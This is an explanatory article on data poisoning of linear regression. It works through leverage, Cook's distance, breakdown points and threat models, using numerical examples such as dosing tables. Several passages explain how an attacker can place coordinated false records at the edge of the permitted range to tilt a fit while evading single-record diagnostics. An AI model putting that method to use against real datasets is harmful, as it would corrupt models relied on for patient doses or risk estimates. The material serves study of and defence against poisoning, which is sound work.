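# Data poisoning of linear regression: why a small share of corrupted training data can cause large errors

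## Linear regression and how its training data can be corrupted

Linear regression predicts a number from other numbers. It multiplies each known quantity by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The weights are calculated from past cases with known answers. Researchers have used linear regression to estimate drug doses, and lenders and insurers use it to estimate risk. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of some of those past cases to make the weights wrong, which causes errors in every later prediction. Statisticians spent decades studying how outliers distort a fit before computer-security researchers began to ask what an attacker could do with access to part of the data. Both groups want to know how many false records are needed to distort a fit, and which ones.

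### The model and its penalties

A record is one row of training data: the values of one or more features, together with a response, the number to predict. With d features x₁ to x_d, the model is

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The weights w are the coefficients, and b is the intercept. An example with five invented patients and a single feature, body weight, shows how the training data determine these numbers.

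| Weight (kg) | Recorded dose (mg/week) | Predicted dose | Residual | Scaled weight | Scaled dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 30 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 33 | 35 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 47 | 45 | +2 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 49 | 50 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions lie on the line 5 + 0.5 × weight, so each extra kilogram adds half a milligram to the predicted weekly dose. A residual is the actual response minus the predicted one. The squares of the five residuals are 1, 4, 0, 4 and 1, and their average, the mean squared error (MSE), is 2. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals, so no other line has a lower MSE on these records. Squaring makes one residual of 10 add as much to the sum as a hundred residuals of 1. A record far from the rest can therefore shift the line a long way. How far also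 depends on the record's leverage, which comes from its features alone.

With many features and few records, OLS starts to fit chance patterns in the data. The usual remedy is a penalty on large coefficients. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write the loss for OLS and its penalized variants as MSE + λΩ(w), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For OLS, Ω is zero. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared coefficients, LASSO the sum of their absolute values, and the elastic net a mixture of the two. On the scaled columns of the table, the OLS slope is 1.11. A penalty of λ = 0.05 reduces it to 0.93 under ridge and 0.91 under LASSO. At λ = 0.3, ridge still leaves a slope of 0.51, while LASSO sets it to exactly zero and drops body weight from the model. Neither penalty distinguishes true records from false ones, and because LASSO selects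 features as well as weighting them, an attacker can target that selection.

Scaling means subtracting the smallest value in a column and dividing by the range, so that every entry falls between 0 and 1. Penalties on coefficient size require scaling because the size of a coefficient depends on units. The same slope is a thousand times smaller per gram than per kilogram. Scaling also changes the MSE, which falls from 2 to 0.0062 on the scaled doses. Multiplying by 18², the squared range of the doses, converts it back to milligrams squared.

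### What counts as poisoning

Machine learning relies on the assumption that the training data represent the data a model will later be used on. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes poisoning as an attack on that assumption, in which someone manipulates the training data to make the model perform worse in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts both inserted and modified training samples as poisoning and defines attacks as deliberate. A poisoned record is therefore one that someone has added or altered to change the fitted model.

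Random measurement error, unlike poisoning, is not designed to do harm. If a model predicts doses and nurses misread them, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the mistakes largely cancel as records accumulate. Random error in a feature, however, flattens the fitted slope no matter how many records there are. Patient data contain many accidental errors. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, a study of heart-failure patients, found 196 probable errors in height or weight, 0.13% of visit records, some apparently from swapped fields. That count includes only entries that imply a body mass index below 10 or above 70, so it misses wrong weights that look ordinary. *A Data Quality Assessment to Inform Hypertension Surveillance* found recorded weights for women ranging from 1.8 to 477 kg in primary-care records from Alberta.

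A biased sample can make a model inaccurate even when every entry is correct. For example, a dosing table with no patients under 80 kg provides little information about the right dose for a 50 kg patient. A contributor can also poison the data by deliberately creating this kind of bias, submitting only the accurate records that shift the fit in the direction he wants.

An evasion attack alters the input to a model that has already been trained. Suppose someone enters 80 kg for a patient who weighs 60. The line 5 + 0.5 × weight returns 45 mg instead of 35, but the coefficients are unchanged, so the next patient still gets the right dose. Poisoning changes the coefficients and therefore affects every later patient. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) also distinguishes the two by timing, with evasion at test time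 and poisoning at training time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker must act at both times, planting a pattern in the training data and later presenting it to the finished model.

If the fifth patient in the table comes from a clinic that records weights in pounds, 90 kg enters the data as 198. OLS then gives a slope of 0.10 and an intercept of 30.8. The predicted dose falls from 50 to about 40 mg for a patient who weighs 90 kg and rises from 30 to about 36 mg for one who weighs 50 kg. A saboteur who entered 198 on purpose would produce the same line, but only the deliberate error counts as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude flaws that do not involve adversarial use from their scope.

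Accidental and deliberate corruption affect a regression through the same arithmetic, so any method that measures how far given records move a fit applies to both. Accidental errors can be easier to repair. If a clinic records weights in pounds instead of kilograms, dividing them by 2.2 corrects them all once someone notices the mistake. A saboteur, however, chooses the entries that do the most damage and can adjust them to pass whatever check is in place. A unit error still resembles an attack more than it resembles random noise, because all its false values are wrong in the same direction.

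*Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) reviewed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300. In one, a physician entered 160 pounds as 160 kg, and the patient received about 15.6 mg too much of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase and hemorrhaged. Each error corrupted the input to a single dosing decision, as an evasion attack would do deliberately. These errors would corrupt training data only if the uncorrected charts were later added to a dataset.

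### What an attacker can change, know and want

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, and any claim about damage or protection applies only under a particular threat model. Most studies let the attacker add records but not change existing ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) explain in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that systems constantly take in new data, such as reviews, user feedback and insurance claims, while editing stored data would first require a break-in. Insiders can corrupt data in other ways. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) considers a company that trains models on its customers' data, and a participant in a jointly trained model who submits false samples. The warfarin dataset that Müller and colleagues study had 59 contributors, who each supplied about 1.7% of the data on average.

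Replacing records gives an attacker more power than adding them. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) explains that an adversary who replaces samples can inspect them first and discard the important ones, while under the additive model the lost samples are random. In the dosing table, for example, deleting the patients of 50 and 90 kg without adding any records raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves every remaining residual at zero.

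*RobustLDS* (2026) describes three formal models of data corruption in regression. In one, the adversary picks which records to corrupt without seeing the data. In Huber's model, each record independently has a probability ε of coming from an arbitrary distribution. Under strong contamination, the adversary sees the whole dataset and can then corrupt up to a share ε of the records in any way. A guarantee proved for either of the first two models, which are weaker, may not hold under strong contamination.

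An attacker may also control only part of a record. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who control only the responses, only the features, or both. The structure of the data can impose this limit. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies lines fitted to the positions of sorted keys, where each key's response is its rank. An attacker who inserts the key 12 between 11 and 13 cannot choose its response, but the insertion raises the rank of every later key by one.

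Attackers' knowledge varies as much, and papers label it inconsistently. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted coefficients. Jagielski and colleagues call an attack black-box if the attacker lacks the training data but can collect a substitute set and knows the features and the algorithm. Under NIST's definitions, that is a gray-box attack. The black-box attacker of Müller and colleagues also has substitute data but does not know what kind of regression is in use. Two "black-box" results can therefore differ simply because one attacker knew more. Steinhardt and colleagues defend assuming full knowledge, arguing that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that determined attackers can often work out the details. This assumption helps a defender estimate the worst case but is a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker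 would achieve.

An attacker may want to cause general error, which security researchers call an availability attack, or wrong predictions for chosen cases, which they call an integrity or targeted attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also consider whether the attacker wants a particular kind of error, such as overestimates. These aims are hard to separate in a small linear model. A line has two coefficients, so anyone who raises the predicted dose at 90 kg while holding it steady at 50 kg also determines every dose in between. Models with dozens of features give an attacker more room to harm predictions for one group and spare the others. In their regression experiments, Jagielski and Carnerero-Cano both aim for general error, which they measure by the rise in MSE on clean data.

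Attackers are limited in how many records they can poison and in what values they can use. Jagielski and colleagues confine every entry to the range of the training data, 0 to 1 after scaling. Müller and colleagues restrict the responses because a room temperature of −400 degrees or an extreme dose would arouse suspicion. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the trade-off between the number of changes and their size. Its example uses the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen from 1900 to 2000, for which OLS finds a slope of −0.1, a warming trend. An imaginary attacker who can alter only the responses wants to erase this trend. If he minimizes the sum of his squared changes, he tilts the whole series, and a least-squares calculation shows that no year needs to change by more than about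 5 days. If he minimizes the sum of absolute changes, he alters a single year at one end by about 170 days. A cap on the number of altered records rules out the first method, and a modest cap on the size of each change rules out the second.

Researchers disagree about how high to set the cap on the number of corrupted training points. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely went above 20% of the training set, since an attacker in a crowdsourced project controls few of the participants. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that sensors often come from a few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so compromising many is little harder than compromising one. The cap should therefore depend on how the data are collected, and should be lower for a registry with 59 independent contributors than for a fleet of identical devices.

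### Two ways to count poisoned records

Papers express the amount of poisoning in two ways and do not always make clear which one they use. If an attacker adds p = 25 poisoned records to n = 100 clean ones, the ratio p/n is 25%, but the poisoned records make up p/(n+p) = 20% of the training set. Strictly speaking, the second figure is the poisoning rate. Jagielski and colleagues define both, with α = p/n and the rate as α/(1+α). (Their text also prints the rate as n/N, where N is the total, but the formula beside it shows that they mean p/N.) Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use p/(n+p), while Steinhardt and colleagues and Müller and colleagues report p/n.

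A poisoning rate can be measured against the clean records or the whole training set. The difference is small at 2% of the clean records, which is 1.96% of the whole set. But the "30% poisoned data" of Steinhardt and colleagues is 23% of the training set. When an attacker replaces records instead of adding them, the total stays fixed and the rate is the share replaced. Replacing 20 of 100 records gives the same 20% rate as adding 25 to 100, but the attacker who replaces records also chooses which clean ones to remove.

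### Early work

Poisoning was first a problem for security software. Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a widely used kind of classifier. In example runs on handwritten digits, adding one point to 100 training samples raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. In 2015 Mei and Zhu framed training-set attacks as a two-level optimization problem, in which the attacker chooses the data and the learner then fits them as well as it can. The same year Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, found that poisoning less than 5% of the training samples could make LASSO's choice of features for detecting malware almost random. Jagielski and colleagues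 published the first systematic study of poisoning regression in 2018, testing several attacks and a new defense on four linear models and three datasets. They describe their work as the first to poison linear regression under different adversarial models. Mei and Zhu had already poisoned least-squares regression in 2015, so the 2018 study was new mainly in its breadth and in letting the attacker optimize the response of each poisoned record along with its features.

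## How one false record moves the fitted coefficients

OLS has an exact formula for its coefficients, so anyone who knows the clean data can calculate the effect of a false record before adding it. The effect depends on the record's features, how far its response is from the line fitted to the clean data, and how many copies of the record are in the training set.

### The shift formula

Let X be a table with one row for each clean record, where each row holds a 1 followed by the record's features. The 1 makes the intercept one more coefficient. Let y be the column of responses and β the column of coefficients. The OLS coefficients solve

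XᵀXβ = Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. With a single feature, XᵀX is a two-by-two table that contains the number of records, the sum of the feature values and the sum of their squares.

Now suppose someone adds p identical records with features x₀ (again with a leading 1) and response y₀. Each copy adds x₀x₀ᵀ to the table on the left and x₀y₀ to the column on the right, so the new coefficients β′ solve

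(XᵀX + p x₀x₀ᵀ)β′ = Xᵀy + p x₀y₀

Replacing Xᵀy with XᵀXβ and rearranging gives

XᵀX(β′ − β) = p x₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀβ′)

The bracket on the right is the false record's residual from the new fit, r′. It is still unknown, because it depends on β′, but it has a simple relation to r₀ = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ, the record's residual from the clean fit. Multiplying both sides by x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹ shows that the prediction at x₀ changes by p h₀ r′, where

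h₀ = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀

is the record's leverage. Whatever the prediction gains, the residual loses, so r′ = r₀ − p h₀ r′, and therefore r′ = r₀ / (1 + p h₀). Putting this value back into the equation gives the shift in the coefficients:

β′ − β = p (XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ r₀ / (1 + p h₀)

The size and sign of the shift depend on the residual r₀. A record exactly on the clean line has r₀ = 0 and changes nothing, however many copies there are. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ distributes the shift among the coefficients. Its entries are small when the clean data contain many records with widely spread features, because such data constrain the coefficients tightly. The denominator accounts for each further copy shifting the coefficients less, because the fit has already moved toward the false records and shrunk their residuals.

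The prediction at x₀ itself changes by

p h₀ r₀ / (1 + p h₀)

Since r₀ is the distance from the clean prediction to the false response y₀, the prediction moves a fraction p h₀ / (1 + p h₀) of the way there. When p h₀ is 1, it moves halfway. The fraction is always below 1, so the prediction approaches the false response without reaching it.

With one feature, the leverage formula needs no matrices. If x̄ is the mean of the clean feature values and S the sum of their squared distances from that mean, then

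h₀ = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S

and the slope changes by p (x₀ − x̄) r₀ / (S(1 + p h₀)). A record at the mean has the lowest possible leverage, 1/n, and cannot tilt the line at all. It can only raise or lower it.

### Five false records among a hundred

In this example, 100 clean records lie exactly on the line y = 0.2 + 0.6x, at x = 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The mean of x is 0.5, and S, the sum of squared deviations from that mean, is 8.33. An attacker adds five records at x = 1 with y = 0, which makes the poisoning rate 5/105, or 4.8%.

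The clean line predicts 0.80 at x = 1, so r₀ is −0.80. The leverage is 0.01 + 0.25/8.33 = 0.04, and p h₀ is 0.2. The prediction at x = 1 therefore moves 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, of the way from 0.80 to 0, to 0.67. The slope changes by 5 × 0.5 × (−0.80) / (8.33 × 1.2) = −0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. The intercept rises from 0.2 to 0.27. Fitting a line to all 105 records from scratch gives the same coefficients.

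The old and new lines cross at x = 1/3. Predictions are now too high below that point and too low above it, even though the attacker added records only at x = 1, because a straight line cannot bend only near the false records. On the clean records, the MSE rises from 0 to 0.0044, equivalent to a typical error of 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first false record lowers the prediction at x = 1 by 0.031, but the fifth lowers it by only 0.023 because the line is already closer to the false records.

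A tight cluster of false records has much the same effect as identical copies. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, simulated 30 good records around the line y = 2 + x, with x between 1 and 4, and added 20 bad ones scattered around the point (7, 2). OLS returned a downward line, with a slope of −0.47 and an intercept of 5.62. If the cluster is treated as 20 copies of its center, the shift formula gives a slope of −0.42. The fit followed the bad records closely because their center has a leverage of 0.93, so p h₀ is about 19 and the prediction at x = 7 moves 95% of the way to the false value. Rousseeuw found that the largest residuals from the OLS line belonged to good records.

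### Leverage, residual and influence

An unusual record, often called an "outlier", may have no effect on a regression. Leverage measures how strongly a record could move the fit. Influence is how much the record actually changes the coefficients, and it is zero if the record's residual is zero.

Three test records, each added alone to the same 100 clean ones, separate these quantities. The record at (3, 2) has a feature value far outside the clean range but lies exactly on the line. The record at (0.5, 2) is in the middle of the range but 1.5 above the line. The record at (3, 0.5) is far outside the range and 1.5 below the line.

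| Added record | Leverage h₀ | Residual r₀ | New slope | New prediction at x = 1 | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.76 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.01 | +1.5 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| (3, 0.5) | 0.76 | −1.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 21 |

The record at (3, 2) does not move the line. In real data such a record might even help, since a correct record far from the others makes the estimate of the slope more precise. The record at (0.5, 2) raises the whole line by 0.015. Only the record at (3, 0.5) causes a serious error, lowering the prediction at x = 1 about as much as the five records at (1, 0) did together.

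The last column measures influence in a single number. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed deleting each record in turn and measuring how far the coefficients move. This does not require refitting the model each time. Setting p = −1 in the shift formula, with the residual and leverage taken from the fit to all the records, gives the effect of deleting one. Cook then scaled the squared movement by the uncertainty of the coefficients. The result, for a model with k coefficients, is

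D = t²h₀ / k

where t is the studentized residual, the record's residual divided by its own standard error, and h₀ is its leverage relative to the other records. (Cook wrote h₀ as the variance of the record's predicted value divided by the variance of its residual, which is the same number.) The calculation needs some scatter in the clean data, so the distances in the table assume a residual standard deviation of 0.1 around an unchanged clean line.

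The records at (0.5, 2) and (3, 0.5) have similar studentized residuals, 8.3 and 7.5 in absolute value, but the second record's Cook's distance is 62 times as large, almost entirely because of its higher leverage. An analyst who ranked records by residual would place the first record, which is nearly harmless, above the second.

Cook interpreted the distance using confidence regions, the sets of coefficient values that are statistically compatible with the data. In his example of a model with three coefficients and 27 records, a distance of 3 means that deleting the record would move the estimate to the edge of the 95% region. He suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, deleting any one record should leave the estimate well within about the 10% region. He also described four hypothetical records with the same distance but different studentized residuals of 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2, with leverage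 that fell from 9 to one third as the residual rose. An analyst could reject the records with residuals of 3 and 5.2 as outliers in the response, but the other two look ordinary and have just as much influence.

The same thing happened when Cook applied his measure to a well-known set of US economic figures for 1947 to 1962, using six features to predict employment. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 the highest leverage, but 1951 had the largest Cook's distance, at 0.61. Neither the residuals nor the leverages alone would have singled it out. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, so the record was probably unusual for a good reason. High influence is a reason to check a record, but it does not show that anyone falsified it.

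Very high leverage can hide an error. In the five-patient dosing table, one clinic's 90 kg was recorded as 198 kg. The OLS line through the other four patients predicts a dose of 111 mg at 198 kg, and the recorded dose of 49 mg is 62 mg below that. When the fit includes the false record, the line passes within 1.7 mg of it, and the false record has the smallest residual of the five. Statistical software usually reports leverage from a fit that includes the record itself, which turns h₀ into h₀/(1 + h₀), a number between 0 and 1. A statistics handout from Carnegie Mellon University explains that when this number is near 1, the line must pass close to the record whatever its response is. For the false record, the number is 0.97.

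By the same handout's rule, leverage is worrisome when it exceeds twice the number of coefficients divided by the number of records. With 101 records and two coefficients, that threshold is 0.0396. A single false record at (1, 0) has a leverage of 0.0385, so it would not be flagged. An attacker can get four times the leverage of a record in the middle by using a feature value at the edge of the normal range, where genuine records also lie.

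Statisticians have proposed many other measures. Welsch and Kuh (1977) offered several in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, the same year Cook introduced his. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, called the number of such measures bewildering and concluded that three of them, with some graphs, were sufficient. Cook's distance considers one deletion at a time, which suits an isolated mistake better than a coordinated attack. Deleting one of the five records at (1, 0) raises the prediction there only from 0.67 to 0.69 because the other four still pull the line down, a problem statisticians call masking.

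### The breakdown point

The shift formula is linear in r₀, so an attacker who can choose any response can move the coefficients as far as he likes with a single record, whatever its leverage. A record at (0.5, 2) raises the clean line by 0.015, while one at (0.5, 1,000,000) raises it by about 9,900.

The breakdown point measures this weakness as the smallest share of corrupted records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 thesis. In his discussion of *Breakdown and Groups*, Hampel (2005) recalled that he had been studying influence functions, which approximate the effect of a small amount of contamination by a straight line, and wanted to know how much contamination there could be before the approximation failed. His rule of thumb was that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and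 still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

This kind of approximation amounts to ignoring the denominator in the shift formula. For five records at (1, 0), it gives a prediction of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.67, a tolerable error. For 25 records, it gives 0 instead of 0.40.

Hampel defined the breakdown point for indefinitely large samples. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the finite-sample version in 1983, and Rousseeuw adopted it for regression. In this version, the breakdown point is the smallest share of the n records whose replacement with arbitrary values can change the estimate without limit. For OLS it is 1/n, since one bad record is enough. If the attacker adds a record instead of replacing one, the share is 1/(n+1). Both shares approach zero as n grows, so many texts give the breakdown point of OLS as 0%. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives 0 for the mean even in small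 samples, because her definition counts the largest number of corrupted values that an estimate can withstand.

The mean is the OLS fit of a model with only an intercept, so one false value can also move it without limit. Leroy and Rousseeuw, in *A New Algorithm for Resistant Regression*, used the six values 21, 23, 25, 26, 26 and 299, whose mean is 70. The first five average 24.2. The value 299 lies 274.8 above that average and has a leverage of 1/5, so it moves the mean by 274.8 × 0.2/1.2 = 45.8. The median of the six values is 25.5 and would be the same if 299 were 299 million. To move the median without limit, an attacker must replace three of the six values. For n values, *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the share that must be replaced as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n.

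No reasonable regression estimator can have a breakdown point much above one half, because beyond that the false records outnumber the genuine ones and nothing in the data shows which group is which. Some methods come close to one half. Rousseeuw points out that replacing squared residuals with absolute ones protects against extreme responses but leaves the breakdown point at zero, because a record with extreme features still has unlimited leverage.

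The definition of the breakdown point counts only infinite changes, which makes it simple but crude. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, defend the use of infinity because the definition would no longer be simple if it used some large number instead. They compare it to differentiation, where a limit describes how a function behaves over small but finite steps. They also show that the definition can mislead, using the OLS slope of a line through the origin, capped to stay between −n and n, where n is the number of records. The capped slope cannot move without limit, so it has a breakdown point of 1, the best possible score. Yet with 100 records, a single false one could move it from 0.6 to 100. Davies and Gather therefore argue that breakdown points are useful only for comparing methods that respond consistently when someone shifts or rescales the data, which the capped slope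 does not.

A breakdown point of 1/n shows that OLS itself has no protection against extreme values, but the breakdown point is a poor estimate of the damage in a system that rejects impossible entries. The size of the false record also matters in recent theory. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that adding one record can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear regression, provided the record is allowed to be large enough.

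### When values must stay within a range

A hospital database can reject a negative dose or a body weight of 5,000 kg, and Jagielski and colleagues restrict both features and responses to the range from 0 to 1. If an attacker can only add records, limiting the responses is enough to prevent breakdown. The OLS line minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so its sum cannot exceed that of a flat line at zero, which is at most 101 for 101 responses between 0 and 1. No clean record can therefore have a residual above about 10, and a line that stays within about 10 units of 100 clean responses spread over the range cannot be arbitrarily steep.

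A false record can ruin the fit even when its effect is finite. If the response must lie between 0 and 1 but the feature can take any value, an attacker can add a record at (10, 0), which has a leverage of 10.8. This reduces the slope of the clean line from 0.6 to 0.003, so the model predicts almost the same value for everyone. Moving the record further out changes the slope little, because it never falls below about −0.01. In a medical dataset where dose is the response, a range check on doses would therefore be of limited use without range checks on weight, age and the other features.

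In the evenly spread example, a single record is nearly harmless because its leverage and its distance from the clean line are both limited. Leverage cannot exceed 0.04 for any x between 0 and 1, and no permitted response lies more than 0.8 from the clean line. One record can therefore change a prediction in that range by at most 0.8 × 0.04/1.04, or 0.031, and an attacker needs more records to cause a larger change. A record at (1, 0) produces the maximum change at x = 1.

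| False records at (1, 0) | Poisoning rate | Share of the way to 0 | Prediction at x = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 17% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 29% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 0.16 | −0.36 |

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the relationship between x and y disappears from the fitted model, and at higher rates it reverses. The damage grows steadily from the first poisoned record, with each new one adding less than the one before, and there is no threshold at which the fit suddenly fails.

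These figures depend on the share of false records and very little on the size of the dataset. At the edge of an evenly spread feature, leverage is close to 4/n, so p h₀ is about 4p/n, which stays the same if both the clean and the false records double. Collecting more data therefore protects against an attacker who can add a fixed number of records, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the contributors.

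Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, proved a similar result for an adversary who deletes records instead of adding them. They assume that the records are independent and have no extreme values, and that the features are not nearly redundant. The effect of the worst possible deletion of k out of n records then vanishes as n grows if k becomes a negligible share of n, but not if k stays proportional to n. They also show that, with d features, the harm is no greater than ordinary sampling error as long as k is far below √(nd)/log n, which is a shrinking share of the dataset as n grows.

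Their assumptions exclude the extreme records that give OLS its low breakdown point, such as a single value of 299 among values near 25. Range limits similarly exclude extreme records supplied by an attacker. Without limits, one record at (10, 0) can flatten the line through 100 clean records, but an attacker restricted by them needs 25 records at (1, 0) to do the same, or 250,000 if the clean dataset contains a million.

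## Why a few percent of false records can be enough

Flattening the line in the evenly spread example took a poisoning rate of 20%. Many datasets are more fragile because false records can all push in the same direction, some features barely vary, some groups of patients are small, and a model with many features has few records for each coefficient. A dataset without these weaknesses can tolerate a few percent of false records with little harm.

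### Random errors cancel and coordinated errors add up

Suppose a faulty device changes the responses of five randomly chosen records among the 100, each by 0.8, up or down with equal probability. Each error moves the slope by its size times the record's distance from the mean of x, divided by 8.33, the sum of the squared distances for all records. Because the signs and positions are random, the five effects largely cancel, and the slope typically changes by about 0.06, compared with 0.2 for five false records at (1, 0).

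Five added records at x = 1 with random errors of 0.8 would typically move the slope by 0.09. Giving all five errors the same sign therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.2 (√5) in the difference, and the rest comes from placing the records at the edge.

The gap between the combined effect of random errors and that of errors in the same direction widens as the dataset grows, because the sum of k random errors grows roughly with √k, while the sum of k errors in the same direction grows with k.

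| Clean records | Faulty or false records | Typical slope change from random errors | Slope change from records at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.006 | −0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.0006 | −0.20 |

Accidental errors can also all have the same sign, like those of the clinic that recorded pounds as kilograms. Such errors don't necessarily change the slope, however. Lowering five randomly chosen responses by 0.8 each lowers the whole line by about 0.04 but changes the slope only by chance. In a large dataset, errors have to be related to the features to tilt the line.

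Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, draw the same distinction. If false responses have nothing to do with the features, suitable methods can recover the true coefficients from enough data even when nearly all the responses are false. If the corrupted records can have any features and any responses, no method can do so. For independent, normally distributed features and noise with standard deviation σ, the smallest achievable error in the coefficients is then of the order of

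σ(√(d/n) + ε)

where d is the number of features, n the number of records and ε the corrupted share. *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* (2017) had already established optimal rates for several kinds of regression under this type of contamination. More data shrinks √(d/n) but leaves ε unchanged. With ten features and 2% corruption, ε is the larger of the two once the dataset exceeds 25,000 records, and collecting more brings little further improvement. The rate describes the best possible method, and OLS can do far worse.

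An attacker who can change only the responses is weaker in principle. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an ideal method could divide the ε term by √log(nε²/d + e), a slowly growing factor where e is about 2.718. For a million records, ten features and 2% corruption, that factor is only about 1.9. They give evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve even this improvement.

### A formula for any set of false records

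The shift formula for identical copies of one record extends to any mixture. Let ε be the poisoning rate, M the average of xxᵀ over the clean records, and M_p the same average over the poisoned ones, where x includes the leading 1. Let r be a poisoned record's residual from the clean fit and E_p an average over the poisoned records. The new coefficients β′ = β + Δ must make the features and residuals uncorrelated across the whole training set:

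(1 − ε)E_c[x(y − xᵀβ′)] + εE_p[x(y − xᵀβ′)] = 0

Here E_c averages over the clean records. Since β is the OLS fit to those records, the first average reduces to −MΔ. The second is E_p[xr] − M_pΔ. Solving for the shift gives

Δ = ε[(1 − ε)M + εM_p]⁻¹E_p[xr]

The average E_p[xr] measures how coordinated the poisoned records are. If positive and negative residuals cancel at every feature value, it is zero and the coefficients do not change. The inverse matrix replaces both (XᵀX)⁻¹ and the denominator in the shift formula. For five records at (1, 0), ε is 5/105, both entries of E_p[xr] are −0.8, and the formula again gives a slope change of −0.2.

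The formula also limits the damage. The MSE on the clean records rises by exactly ΔᵀMΔ. Let R be the root-mean-square residual of the false records from the clean fit, and let s be the root-mean-square change in the predictions at those records. Multiplying the equation for Δ by Δᵀ and dividing by 1 − ε gives

ΔᵀMΔ + (p/n)s² = (p/n)E_p[(xᵀΔ)r] ≤ (p/n)sR

The rise in MSE is therefore at most (p/n)(sR − s²), which is largest when s is half of R. Whatever records the attacker adds, and however many features the model has, the clean MSE under OLS rises by no more than

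(p/n)R²/4

For five false records per 100 clean ones, each 0.8 from the clean line, this ceiling is 0.008. In the evenly spread example the actual rise is 0.0044, a little over half. At the ceiling, the typical error added to a prediction is R√(p/n)/2, which is 7% of R at two false records per 100 and 11% at five. Because of the square root, cutting the number of false records to a quarter only halves this worst-case error, which is much of the reason a small share can cause large errors. The ceiling applies to the clean training records, however, and predictions for new patients who do not resemble them can be less accurate.

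### Features that vary little

False records can easily change a coefficient when the clean values of its feature lie close together. In a variant of the example, the 100 clean records lie on the same line, y = 0.2 + 0.6x, and x still averages 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.29. The sum of squared deviations of x falls from 8.33 to 1, and the leverage at x = 1 rises from 0.04 to 0.26. Adding three false records at (1, 0), a poisoning rate of 2.9%, changes the slope from 0.6 to −0.07.

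The prediction at x = 1 falls from 0.80 to 0.45, but most clean records are far from x = 1. The MSE on the clean records rises by 0.0047, about as much as in the evenly spread example with five false records, and a typical prediction is off by 0.07. Someone who only predicted responses for ordinary patients might not notice the error, but anyone who used the coefficient to decide whether x matters would reach the wrong conclusion.

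The example also depends on the system accepting x = 1, which is five standard deviations above the clean mean. If the clean values were evenly spread and the permitted range ended at the highest of them, about 0.67, a false record at that edge would have a leverage of 0.04, as before. Three such records with a response of 0 would move the prediction at the edge 11% of the way to zero, compared with 44% for three records at x = 1 and the prediction there. Low variation is dangerous when the permitted range is wide compared with the spread of the usual values, as with a laboratory measurement that is nearly constant in most patients but very high in a few.

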